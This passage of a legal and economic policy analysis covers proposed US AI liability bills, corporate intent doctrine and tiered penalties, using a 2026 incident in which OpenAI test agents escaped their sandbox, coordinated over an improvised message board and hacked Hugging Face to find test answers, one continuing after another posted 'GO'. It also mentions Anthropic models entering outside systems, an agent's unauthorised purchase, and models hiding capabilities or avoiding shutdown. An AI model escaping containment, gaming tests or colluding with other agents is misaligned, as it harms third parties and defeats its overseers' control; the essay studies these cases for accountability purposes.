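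The senators' draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on how broadly they word that part, it could displace the reporting duties in California and New York, and prevent states from adopting either of the institute's model bills. The AI LEAD Act instead lets states enact stronger protections.

### Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents

In the autumn of 2026, Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, to cover developers of AI agents and the operators who deploy them.

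News reports disagree about whether the senators have introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had, but Roll Call described it that same day as upcoming legislation. In a press release distributed by Targeted News Service, Hawley wrote that he and Murphy had "announced" the bill. A sponsor who had introduced a bill would normally say so, so they probably had not introduced it by then.

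Reports also differ about how much fault the bill requires. Hawley says it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The most detailed account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), from the Taiwanese news service Sun Media, suggests a lower threshold of negligence for developers. In that account, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it. Stanciuc similarly says developers would have to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

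If these accounts are right, the "should have known" standard would rarely matter for the largest developers, because they already know that their agents can hack. Their liability would depend on which safeguards were reasonable. Civil courts often decide that question, but this bill would also impose criminal liability. Carelessness can also be a crime under the Clean Water Act, and some courts have not required gross negligence.

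Operators would get more protection. As 葉 describes the bill, an operator is liable only if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. This wording is odd because it applies recklessness to the software rather than the operator. The senators may have meant to make operators liable for their own recklessness, which would fit Hawley's summary better.

The hacking law already covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out. The firm suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a powerful model hacking tasks with its safeguards deliberately switched off. However, that provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, whereas the new rule for developers, as 葉 describes it, would not require anyone to have intended the break-in.

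Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, including for conspiracy and attempts. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Prison would be a severe penalty for negligence, so it matters whether the final text requires recklessness, as Hawley says it does.

At the hearing, Hawley argued that anyone who makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage it causes, such as a crashed hospital emergency room. Most Republicans on his subcommittee were wary of new AI rules. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised competition with China. That objection applies to regulation in general, but less to a rule that punishes only recklessness than to one that punishes carelessness.

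### Immunity below recklessness

Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026, and OpenAI has backed it. The bill starts from almost the same threshold as the ARCH Act but reaches the opposite result. It concerns "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

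A developer would not be liable for such harm if it:

- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a report on the model when it was released, with a summary of its test results.

Suppose a model helps someone build a biological weapon that kills 200 people. The developer had tested for this danger with a method that its competitors had abandoned as unreliable, but nobody at the company realised the method was poor. This looks negligent but not reckless. If the developer had described the method in its protocol and followed it, the victims' families could recover nothing from it under SB 3444, while the ARCH Act would require it to compensate them in full.

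Proof of recklessness would only remove the developer's immunity. It would not increase what the developer owes, and the families would still have to win a negligence or product liability case under existing law. SB 3444 is therefore a recklessness-only rule for the worst harms, with a publication requirement. Existing law would continue to apply to smaller harms, so a developer could be liable for carelessly causing 50 deaths but not 200.

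The publication requirement gives developers a reason to write down their safety measures and follow them. But the protocol need only contain a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity. Developers can therefore make vague commitments, which are easier to keep, as they can under the frameworks in California and New York.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements for AI models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Read literally, the bill would then treat the developer as having met every condition for immunity, including not being reckless. A court would probably read this more narrowly, since the exception for reckless developers would otherwise have little effect.

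The bill provides no penalty of its own, even for a false statement to the attorney general about a federal agreement. It would also stop applying if Congress or a federal agency set overlapping requirements, which the three senators' draft might do.

### Orders and crimes

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. Companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence such as the model's weights, according to Lieu's office.

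The department could act if an AI caused ten or more deaths or over $100 million in damage, each a tenth of the ARCH Act's threshold. It could also act before any damage occurred, for example if a model tried to hide its capabilities or avoid a shutdown. FindLaw asks how anyone would know if a model became good at hiding what it can do.

An order makes a good base duty because it is easy to tell whether a company obeyed. To prove a violation, the department would need only the order and evidence that the model was still running. Reports differ on the maximum penalty, which affects how strongly it would deter companies. An article on the website of Lieu's office gives $20 million a day, while the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives $20 million per violation. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $600 million under a daily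 maximum, but might owe only $20 million under a per-violation maximum, an amount the largest developers could easily afford.

Neither figure depends on fault, so a company that deliberately ignored an order would face the same maximum as one that tried to comply and failed. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said that Congress needed to act because advanced models were already hacking companies (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Lieu's office, 2026).

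Sen. Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with senators from both parties. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose AI solicits or produces sexual content with minors, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Companies would have to verify users' ages (Roll Call, 2025). The bill also targets chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves or others. Under the bill as introduced, a company commits these crimes only if it knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it, and each offence carries a fine of up to $100,000.

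Checking ages is a suitable base duty because an investigator can open an account and see whether the company does it. But the crimes concern what the chatbot does with children, so a company that deliberately skipped the check would commit one only if its chatbot also posed a prohibited risk.

### The drafts compared

The table gives the terms of each draft as far as its sponsors or reporters have made them public.

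| Draft | Trigger | Proof for the base tier | Aggravated tier | Enforcer | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARCH Act (state model bill) | Catastrophic harm | A frontier model caused the harm | None | Victims; state attorney general | Penalties: $5 million per violation, unlimited for critical infrastructure |
| CLAIM Act (federal draft) | Harm caused by AI | Causation, but not lack of care | None reported | Injured third parties | None reported |
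| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Harm caused by an AI system | A defect, lack of care or broken promise, and causation | None | Individuals; US and state attorneys general | No amount set |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (state model bill) | Harm caused by a frontier model | A defect and causation | None | Injured people | None |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Poor protection against catastrophic risks | Not published | Not published | Federal government | Not published |
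| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced) | Hacking by an AI agent | No base tier; reports differ on whether developers must be reckless or only negligent | None reported above that threshold | US and state attorneys general; civil suits | Not reported |
| Illinois SB 3444 (state bill) | Critical harm | No base tier for developers that meet the publication rules | Recklessness or intent removes the immunity | Victims, under existing law | None |
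| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Breach of an order or another duty | The breach | None reported | Homeland Security | $20 million, per day or per violation |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | A missing age check or disclosure; harmful chatbots | The missing check or disclosure | Knowledge or recklessness, but only for harmful chatbots | Government | $100,000 per criminal offence |

None of the published terms gives the same duty both an easily proved base penalty and a heavier one for recklessness or intent. The GUARD Act has both kinds of rule but applies them to different conduct. The Kill Switch Act has the simplest base tier. Its sponsors could add an aggravated tier by setting a higher daily penalty for companies that knowingly disobey an order or conceal an incident. The AI LEAD Act would also need little redrafting, because Congress has not yet decided the size of its civil penalties.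 Congress could set a moderate amount for breaching a safety law and a multiple of that amount for doing so recklessly.

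## Can intent or recklessness be proved when an AI agent does the damage?

An aggravated tier requires proof of what someone knew or wanted. That is difficult when an AI agent chooses the harmful act, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have and tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The agents found a way out, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted more than 1,200 agents that exchanged messages to coordinate the attack and about 700 that carried it out (cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

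No human directed these actions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but people at the company had seen signs of trouble. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw that there had been forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff closed the holes they knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or realise what it implied. Six days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

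### A hacking law written for people

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already grades some offences by state of mind. A person who damages someone else's computer faces, for a first offence:

- up to ten years in prison for sending code or commands with the intention of causing the damage;
- up to five years for breaking in intentionally and causing the damage recklessly;
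- up to one year for breaking in intentionally and causing damage and a loss, however careful the person was.

The two longer sentences also require serious harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Every level of offence requires somebody to have acted intentionally. The law does not recognise an AI agent as a person who can commit a crime, so the agent's intentions, if it has any, do not count. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, in which case the company did not commit even the lowest of these offences.

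Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system commits the intrusion. They discuss two older cases that might help a prosecutor. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He did not mean to damage anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a remote software update accidentally damaged a car, and a federal judge in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent.

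Both cases suggest that a defendant can be liable for damage it did not want. But Morris meant his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update. OpenAI had built a barrier to keep its agents away from outside systems. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted the agents to get past that barrier or was practically certain they would.

Victims can also sue under the hacking law. They only have to show that a violation is more likely than not, but they must still prove every part of it, including intent. The civil provision rules out claims for negligent software design, and negligent design is probably the accusation that best fits the Hugging Face incident.

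In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Paul Ohm's case for strict liability

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the attack was a concrete example of gaps in the law. He still saw a place for criminal law. But he warned that hacking statutes might not work in some cases because they require intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human perpetrators, Roll Call reported. He also said that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group exploits them, according to 葉.

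Ohm suggested that Congress could let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also suggested that Congress could avoid having to prove intent by making developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries connected with an AI-related cyber incident.

The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that Congress would probably have to act, because courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

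Ohm's strict liability would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody there was physically hurt. The company would have had to sue under the hacking law, which it already has the right to do. A new right to sue would add little unless Congress also removed the need to prove intent.

Ohm's strict liability and the existing criminal law would make a rough two-tier system for physical injuries. A company would pay compensation even if it was not at fault, and prosecutors could bring charges if someone had intended the break-in. But under these rules, a company that ignored a clear warning would owe no more than one that could not have known.

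### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company has no mind, so courts must decide whose state of mind to attribute to it. That decision can determine whether the aggravated tier applies.

US federal courts make it easiest for prosecutors to convict a company. A company is guilty of a crime if an employee of any rank committed it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), where a railway's staff had given illegal discounts on sugar shipments. If a junior engineer had steered OpenAI's agents towards Hugging Face to get a better test score, OpenAI could have been guilty even if the engineer was breaking its rules.

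Other rules count only the conduct of senior people. Under the American Law Institute's Code, a company can be convicted of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" took part in the crime, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco store had advertised washing powder at a price it was not offering, because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. The judges held that his failure was not the company's own. This approach favours large companies, whose senior managers are usually further from the work.

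A third possibility is to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. The First Circuit approved this instruction, partly because a company could otherwise avoid liability by dividing information among its employees.

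But courts have been reluctant to find a guilty mind in this way. In a 2010 case against the government contractor Science Applications International, another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine innocent employees' knowledge to prove that the company had knowingly made false claims. Even in the bank's case, the jury also had to find that the bank had wilfully broken the reporting law.

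The choice of rule matters a great deal for the Hugging Face incident. By OpenAI's account, one team knew in May that agents had got online, and the tests resumed in July under leaders who did not understand the danger. A court that combined what the team and the leaders knew might conclude that OpenAI had knowingly restarted tests on agents that could escape. The case for recklessness would be much weaker if the court required a single person to have had all of that knowledge.

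A statute could reduce this problem by requiring staff to pass warnings to a named person who can stop the test. Failing to pass on a warning would breach the base duty, and whether the company fell into the aggravated tier would depend on what the named person knew. OpenAI is already writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

### Which records could prove recklessness?

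Recklessness requires awareness, so a document's date matters as much as its content. After the attack, OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system. It also found that models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. These results would be strong evidence of recklessness if managers had read them in June. But OpenAI produced them after the attack, so they show what it could have found out beforehand, which is evidence of negligence.

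An internal warning is most useful as evidence if it describes the danger that later occurred and the recipient replied to it. Suppose an engineer emailed a manager in May to say that agents were getting online, and the manager replied and then restarted the tests in July. That exchange might be enough to prove that the manager knew of the danger. An unread log entry would prove very little. The record of the decision to continue may also show who approved it and whether they rejected a precaution to save time.

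Automatic alerts could make awareness easier to prove in future, because the records should show who received an alert and when. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company has since connected the software to automatic alerts. When an alert is in the most severe category, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

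Records can also protect a company. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that reduce safeguards for a test to write down their risk assessment, the containment they are relying on and who approved the decision. A company that honestly judged the risk to be very small was not consciously ignoring a serious one, even if its judgement was poor. Some companies may still prefer not to create records that a prosecutor could use.

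OpenAI has a reasonable defence to an accusation of recklessness. It had tested the barrier, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. It was also running the tests to find out what safeguards its models needed, and recklessness requires a risk that was unjustified as well as serious. However, after a security incident, it restarted the tests without its monitoring software, which looks careless. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone with authority over the tests understood that the agents might get out again.

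### Should the agent's own state of mind count?

OpenAI's agents left more evidence of their reasoning than human intruders usually do. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still needed a solution. Another recognised that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face and paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. If an employee had written what the first two agents wrote, prosecutors would probably use it to show that the employee knew the access was unauthorised.

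An intention to cause damage would be harder to prove. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated destructive commands to cloud services. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action, but they did so to stop other agents from moving private data.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge AI systems by objective standards, such as whether a system's behaviour was reasonable, instead of looking for intentions. Courts would hold the people and companies behind the system responsible. A company should not owe less care because it used an AI agent instead of a human one. For the Hugging Face attack, a court would ask whether OpenAI had done enough to contain a risky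 system, and would not have to decide what an agent meant by "arguably unauthorized".

The opposite proposal is to give AI agents legal duties of their own. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars want to apply this rule to companies that use AI agents. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, the rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass. An agent without legal duties cannot commit a tort, so the company would not be liable under this rule. The institute also expects courts to develop better rules if they can consider AI systems as they are, instead of always comparing them with humans.

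Giving agents duties could therefore help victims get compensation, but it would be a poor basis for an aggravated tier. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2026, a misconfiguration left some of Anthropic's hacking tests connected to the internet, and its models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The models may therefore have treated the targets as part of the test, and a human who honestly made that mistake would have a good argument that the intrusion was not intentional.

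If the penalty depended on what the agent believed, Anthropic might owe less than OpenAI only because the two companies had told their models different things. A developer could also reduce its liability by telling its agents that every target was authorised, and that might make the agents more dangerous.

Companies also do not automatically pay more when a human employee has bad intentions. In California, an employee's malice exposes a corporation to punitive damages only if someone senior was involved. Ayres and Balkin's approach fits a tiered rule better. Courts could judge the agent's conduct objectively for the base tier and make the aggravated tier depend on what people at the company knew.

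### California's law against blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

A suit over the Hugging Face attack could be an early test of the law. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on AB 316 and California's hacking law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without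 merit".

AB 316 does not remove the need to prove knowledge. LASST accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing the access, and it must prove both the knowledge and the lack of permission. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group also accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, an allegation that bears on the knowledge requirement.

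OpenAI will probably reply that it did not know its agents were entering Hugging Face. LASST could object that this is the forbidden defence reworded. OpenAI has the stronger argument, because denying knowledge disputes part of the claim, whether the intruder was an AI system or an employee.

LASST may also have to show that it has the right to sue. California's hacking law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue, and AB 316 refers to harm to the plaintiff. Hugging Face would have a more obvious claim.

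AB 316 should be more useful in cases that do not require proof of knowledge. In a negligence case, for example, a developer might argue that its agent's unexpected decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. AB 316 makes that argument much harder, although the developer can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. A tiered statute would benefit from a similar provision at its base tier, where the claimant has to link the company to the harm but need not prove what anyone knew.

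The suit also asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the court grants a sufficiently clear order, a future break-in would be easier to punish, because LASST would only need to show that OpenAI knew of the order and did not comply.

### Three versions of a break-in

Suppose a frontier developer is testing its agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The agents get out and break into a payroll company, which spends $3 million repairing its systems. The harm is the same in each of these versions:

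- **Unknown flaw:** the barrier had passed every available test, and nobody could have found the flaw that let the agents out.
- **Ignored warning:** an engineer had told the head of testing that agents were getting online. He replied that the tests had to finish by Friday and let them continue.
- **Deliberate attack:** the head of testing ordered the agents to break into the payroll company and wreck its systems, because it had dropped the developer as a supplier.

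We assume here that the tiered rule has a harm-based duty. A developer owes a base penalty if its agents enter an outside system without permission, and a heavier one if somebody in charge of the agents acted recklessly, knowingly or intentionally. The table uses 葉's description of Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, which requires developers to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking.

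| Rule | Unknown flaw | Ignored warning | Deliberate attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing hacking law | Not liable | Probably not liable, because nobody intended the break-in | Liable for the most serious damage offence |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Not liable if its safeguards were reasonable | Liable | Liable |
| ARCH Act | Pays nothing, because the harm is too small | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
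| Tiered rule | Base penalty | Heavier penalty | Heavier penalty |

The existing hacking law works well against a deliberate attack. The head of testing would not escape liability by using an AI agent, just as Morris did not escape it by using a self-copying program. A federal court could also convict the company, because the head of testing was acting for the developer. The law is weak when he ignored a warning and so knew about the danger, but did not want the agents to break in anywhere.

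Hawley and Murphy's bill would close that gap. Graham says liability under it would be both criminal and civil, so the payroll company could probably recover its $3 million. But the bill has a single threshold for developers, and no heavier penalty has been reported for those well above it. If the threshold is recklessness, as Hawley describes it, the results for these three versions stay the same.

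The ARCH Act does not apply because $3 million is far below its $1 billion threshold for property damage. If the agents had instead caused a major disruption to the electricity grid, the developer would in all three versions owe the victims the same compensation under the act.

Only the tiered rule covers all three versions and distinguishes the unknown flaw from the ignored warning and the deliberate attack. Legislators could add a third level for intent if they wanted to penalize the deliberate attack more heavily than the ignored warning.

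The real Hugging Face incident falls somewhere between the unknown flaw and the ignored warning. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke in, so a regulator could prove base-tier liability from the company's own report. A heavier penalty would depend on evidence of what the company's leaders understood when testing resumed.

Other base-tier cases could be harder because victims may not know whose agents attacked them, or that they were attacked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI linked it to its own agents only on 20 July. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusion. A harm-based duty would therefore also need a reporting duty, with a penalty for developers that discover a break-in by their agents and do not disclose it.

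A conduct-based duty to run monitoring software on every test of a model that can hack would have put OpenAI in breach as soon as the tests began.

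## Would a base tier plus aggravated tiers deter better than a single standard?

A tiered rule discourages ordinary carelessness, which a recklessness-only rule leaves unpunished. It also gives companies a stronger reason to act on warnings than strict liability with the same base payment does. But the simplest economic models give little support for a heavier penalty for recklessness or intent, because if courts always caught the company responsible and it could always pay, charging it for the harm would be enough to deter it. The case for aggravated tiers therefore depends largely on how often companies escape liability and on whether some risks are never worth taking.

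### How much care, and how much activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) separated two decisions that affect how many accidents happen: how carefully to do something risky and how much of it to do.

Both rules can produce the right amount of care. In a later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, the aim is to minimise

x + p(x)h

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Take the second sensor for the refrigeration system, which costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of losing $400,000 of fish from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Without it, the expected loss is $8,000. With it, the sensor and the remaining expected loss come to $4,000. Under strict liability the company bears whichever total it chooses, so it buys the sensor. Under negligence, if courts expect the sensor, the company pays $2,000 for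 it and owes nothing for later accidents, so it buys the sensor too.

Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $2,000 of expected loss, while under strict liability the company does. Suppose equipping one more cold store earns the company $3,000 before these costs and benefits nobody else. Under negligence, the company makes $1,000 and takes the job. Under strict liability, it would lose $1,000 and turn the job down, which is the better result because the job costs more than it is worth. Shavell's example is a taxi firm whose drivers are all careful. Under negligence, fares don't include the cost of injuries to pedestrians they still hit, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

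This assumes that the victims are strangers, such as fishermen who rent space in the cold store. Customers who know the risk treat it as part of the price, and then both rules lead to the same number of stores. They don't need to know exact probabilities. A good idea of the overall expected cost is enough, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*. If they underestimate that cost, they buy too much under negligence. If they can't tell careful sellers from careless ones, a seller gains nothing in the market by being careful.

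Many of the harms that worry AI researchers would fall on strangers, like the payroll company in the hypothetical break-in. Weil compares AI developers with a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Deciding to build a dangerous model is likewise a choice about activity rather than care, and Weil expects courts to leave it unquestioned. Negligence liability can still improve care. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that it could push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

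A tiered rule's effect on how many risky models developers release depends on its base duty. Under a harm-based duty, a developer pays even for accidents that happen despite every sensible precaution, so it has a reason to release fewer risky models. Under a conduct-based duty, a developer that files its reports and runs its tests owes nothing for those accidents. A tiered statute built only on reports and tests would therefore share negligence's weakness, which is that developers who meet the standard don't have this reason to release fewer risky models.

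Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply. Shavell points out that the court needs to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also know how much care was best and how much the defendant took. Negligence gives drivers no reason to take a precaution that courts can't observe, such as checking the mirror often. AI developers make many choices like this during training that nobody outside the company will see.

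Shavell proved that when victims can also prevent accidents, no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's care can lead both the company and the victim to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, and such a rule can't make both of them bear it.

### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter, gave lawmakers a way to choose between charging for harm and forbidding it. The Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* summarises the article. A price is money that people must pay to do something the law permits, such as a parking meter fee, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids, such as a large fine for blocking a fire hydrant.

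People respond differently to prices and sanctions. Drivers who pay for parking by the hour will stay a little less if the rate goes up a little. A sanction instead imposes a penalty once someone crosses the line between legal and illegal, and that penalty is usually more than enough to keep people on the legal side. Moderate changes in its size therefore have little effect, while moving the line has a large one.

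Cooter advises officials to set a price if they can measure the harm but don't know how people should behave. If they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, he advises a sanction. He classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. A price usually varies with the harm and ignores the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually varies with the state of mind.

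A tiered rule with a harm-based duty combines a price for causing harm with a sanction for recklessness or intent. This suits AI fairly well because legislators can say that nobody should ignore a report that a new model is hacking into hospitals, even though few of them could say how much testing the model needs.

A conduct-based duty is harder to classify. Legislators mean it as a sanction, but a company may treat a small penalty as the price of skipping the duty. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is low enough to encourage this. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and introduced a small fine at six of them for collecting a child late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents aren't AI companies, and the fine was tiny, but the result is a reason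 not to set the base penalty very low.

*Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) argues that compensation is enough to discourage lapses, because a company that must pay for them will spend a sensible amount on avoiding them, but that deterring deliberate wrongs takes a larger penalty. Suppose the head of product earns the company $1 million by releasing the refrigeration system before the fishing season, and the only harm is $400,000 of spoiled fish. If the company pays only for the fish, it is still $600,000 ahead. The release stops being profitable only if the company expects to pay more than it gains, whatever the victim loses.

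He also gives a reason to set the heavier amounts by statute. Juries agree fairly well about which wrongs are worse but not about how much defendants should pay for them. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in recent American awards had ranged from 1:10 to 410,000:1. Those figures predate *State Farm*, which reined in the highest ratios.

### Making up for the chance of escape

The best-known economic theory of punitive damages has no role for recklessness as such. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Their formula for total damages is

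D = h / q

where h is the harm and q is the chance that a court holds the injurer liable. If the harm is $100 million and the injurer gets away with it three times out of four, q is 0.25 and total damages should be $400 million. Of this, $300 million is punitive. The injurer then expects to pay $100 million, the same as the harm.

The multiplier can become very large for small AI errors. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Few people would sue over that amount. If one victim in a thousand did, the formula would set total damages at $31,430 for each successful claim. A regulator that collected one penalty for all the purchases could achieve much the same deterrence without giving one customer a windfall.

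Calandrillo (2012) concludes that courts have no good reason to require reprehensible or intentional conduct before awarding punitive damages. He argues that a defendant that escaped liability by luck should pay extra, while one that was sure to get caught should not, however badly it behaved.

If higher penalties are meant only to offset the chance that a company escapes liability, a heavier penalty for concealing an incident would fit that aim better than one for ignoring a risk. This is a serious challenge to the aggravated tier. A reckless company may be more likely to escape, since an embarrassing memo gives it more reason to hide what happened, but it could also be reckless openly. Concealment matters for AI because the victims of a break-in may not notice it.

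Polinsky and Shavell mention one other reason for extra damages, which is to take away gains that society doesn't regard as legitimate, such as the satisfaction of hurting someone. This would support a heavier penalty for the saboteur who wanted the wholesaler's fish to rot. It less clearly supports one for the head of product, whose gain was ordinary revenue from an early sale.

### An invented example

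This hypothetical example shows what each part of a tiered rule contributes. An AI system causes $100 million of harm. The developer owes $100 million if the claimant proves a breach of the base duty, which has a probability of 0.6. The developer owes another $300 million if the claimant also proves recklessness. The probability of proving both is 0.2.

A careless developer expects to pay 0.6 × $100 million, or $60 million. A reckless one expects to pay that plus 0.2 × $300 million, for a total of $120 million. Under a recklessness-only rule with a $400 million penalty, the careless developer expects to pay nothing and the reckless one $80 million.

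The table adds three other rules. Under negligence, the claimant has a 0.4 chance of proving carelessness. One version of strict liability follows Polinsky and Shavell's formula and raises the payment to about $167 million ($100 million divided by 0.6). The last column shows what happens if the developer has only $150 million.

| Rule | Could not have known | Careless | Reckless | Reckless, with only $150 million |
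| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered rule | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million | $70 million |
| Strict liability at $100 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Strict liability at $167 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $90 million |
| Negligence at $100 million | Nothing | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Recklessness only at $400 million | Nothing | Nothing | $80 million | $30 million |

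These are expected payments once the harm has happened. Before it happens, a developer also considers how likely it is. Suppose an engineer warns that a model has a 30 percent chance of causing the harm, and a $17 million fix would cut that chance to 10 percent. The fix is worthwhile because it prevents an expected $20 million of harm.

A developer that ignores the warning is reckless. Under the tiered rule, it expects to pay 30 percent of $120 million, or $36 million. If it pays $17 million for the fix, it expects to pay 10 percent of $60 million, or $6 million, in liability. The fix cuts its expected liability by $30 million, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability at $100 million or under negligence, the fix would cut expected liability by only $12 million, which isn't enough to justify the expense. Under the recklessness-only rule, the reduction is $24 million, which is enough. But that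 rule fails where nobody warned the developer, because a careless company expects to pay nothing and may decide that it is safer not to look for risks.

Strict liability at $167 million also gets the right result, because the fix saves the developer the same $20 million that it saves everyone else. Courts don't have to determine what anyone knew. But legislators would need a good estimate of the chance of escape, which nobody has for AI, and they would have to accept larger bills for companies that could not have known. The tiered rule keeps those bills smaller, but at $60 million, blameless and careless developers pay less than the harm they cause.

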